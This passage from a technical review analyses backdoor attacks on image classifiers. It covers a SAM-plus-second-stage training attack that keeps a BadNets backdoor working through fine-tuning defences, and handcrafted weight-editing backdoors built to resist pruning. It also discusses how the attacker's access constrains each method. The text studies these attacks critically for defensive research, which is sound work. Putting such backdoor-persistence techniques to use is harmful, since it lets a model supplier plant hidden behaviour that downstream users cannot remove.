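Pham and colleagues tested each part separately on a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR in per cent after ordinary fine-tuning at a low and a higher learning rate, after NAD, and after FT-SAM. NAD uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide the fine-tuning.

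| Backdoor training | Fine-tuning, low rate | Fine-tuning, higher rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.08 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| SAM only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Second stage only | 96.31 | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone protected the backdoor mainly from FT-SAM, and the second stage alone protected it mainly from the other defences. Combining them preserved the backdoor completely. The attack was less successful on ten ImageNet classes, where FT-SAM reduced the success rate of a Blend backdoor to between 36 and 63 per cent, depending on the version of the second stage.

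Pham and colleagues explain the results with the limit given earlier, that near a minimum the loss rises by at most about ½ λ_max r². Here r is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and the loss is measured on the original mixture of clean and poisoned images. SAM should make λ_max small, and the second stage should make r small because the network already fits clean images well.

However, they did not measure λ_max. They showed that gradients were much smaller at the start of fine-tuning than in an ordinary backdoored network, and that the ASR stayed high along a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Small gradients may simply mean that the weights hardly moved, as Zhu and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a Blend network. The straight line covers only the direction that fine-tuning took, and the loss could still be steep in other directions.

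The FT-SAM column is better evidence that flatness matters, because SAM alone raised the ASR there from 2.50 to 99.99 per cent. A network trained with SAM should already have a low loss at the perturbed weights where FT-SAM calculates its gradients, which would leave FT-SAM little to correct.

If SAM did produce a flat region, a backdoor can work without a sharp minimum, though ordinary training on poisoned data might still tend to end in one. Karim and colleagues' curvature penalty weakened a BadNets backdoor, whereas SAM left the ASR at 100 per cent here, so the effect of flattening on a backdoor seems to depend on the method. The result also counts against any detector that treats sharpness as a necessary sign of a backdoor.

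Of the attacks in this section, this one comes closest to training directly against the 2021 effect. SAM penalises a network if a small weight change raises its loss, including its loss on correctly labelled clean images. It should therefore discourage weights where a small change would make the network assign clean images to the target class. But the changes SAM guards against are very small compared with those in ANP, which lets every neuron change by up to 40 per cent.

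Pham and colleagues removed filters one by one from the last layers and found that their backdoors generally survived this better than ordinary ones. They credit SAM with making the network more stable under perturbation. However, they did not choose the filters by sensitivity, and they did not run ANP or search for an adversarial neuron perturbation.

### Writing the backdoor into the weights

A supply-chain attacker can also edit the weights of a trained network. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that finds neurons with little effect on clean accuracy, makes them respond strongly to the trigger, and connects them to the target class. The attack also adjusts their biases to keep the neurons inactive on most clean images, which makes them harder to change by fine-tuning.

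A more negative bias also increases the perturbation needed to activate a neuron, according to the single-neuron threshold worked out earlier. Handcrafted neurons might therefore be less sensitive than trained ones, but the paper did not test this. It added random noise to the weights until clean accuracy fell by 5 per cent, and the ASR was still at least 98 per cent in every network. As with Grond, this shows that the trigger still works after noise is added, but not whether clean images activate the backdoor.

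A test with adversarial examples is more relevant. In networks backdoored by poisoning, small adversarial changes to clean images tended to produce the target class. The handcrafted networks showed no such bias. A backdoor therefore doesn't always bias a network towards the target class, and the bias may come from learning the backdoor from poisoned data. However, the test perturbed images, so its result might not hold for weight perturbations.

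The paper also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue on triggered images in small fully connected networks. It was lower in the handcrafted network than in the poisoned one in four of five comparisons, by a factor of 3 to 77. But the standard deviation was larger than the average in all five handcrafted networks. These figures do not show a sharp minimum, though the paper still suggests that handcrafting creates one that is hard to find.

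Editing weights directly does not by itself protect a backdoor from ANP, which disabled DFBA's chain of single neurons. The handcrafted attack alters more neurons, chosen to resist pruning. Its ASR was at least 81 per cent after fine-pruning, but the paper reports no test against ANP.

### Why the type of attacker matters

All of these methods require control of training or the weights. Xu and Koffas tried to replace Grond's training step with a change to the data alone. They added the trigger to some images from other classes and kept the correct labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. The most successful version had an ASR of 90.78 per cent before CLP and 5.84 per cent afterwards. Adding the trigger to more of these images weakened the attack even without a defence.

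An attacker who can only poison data can still choose an attack that partly survives ANP, such as Narcissus or Adap-Blend, but cannot make prominent neurons less prominent while the victim trains the network. People who train their own networks with trusted code therefore rule out Grond's training step, the two-stage attack and direct editing, even if some of their data are poisoned.

People who download a finished model have no such protection. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* argues that no defence can find or remove every backdoor in such a model, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. It recommends that suppliers provide a cryptographic proof that they trained the model as agreed. When the paper appeared, such proofs were possible in principle but too inefficient to use.
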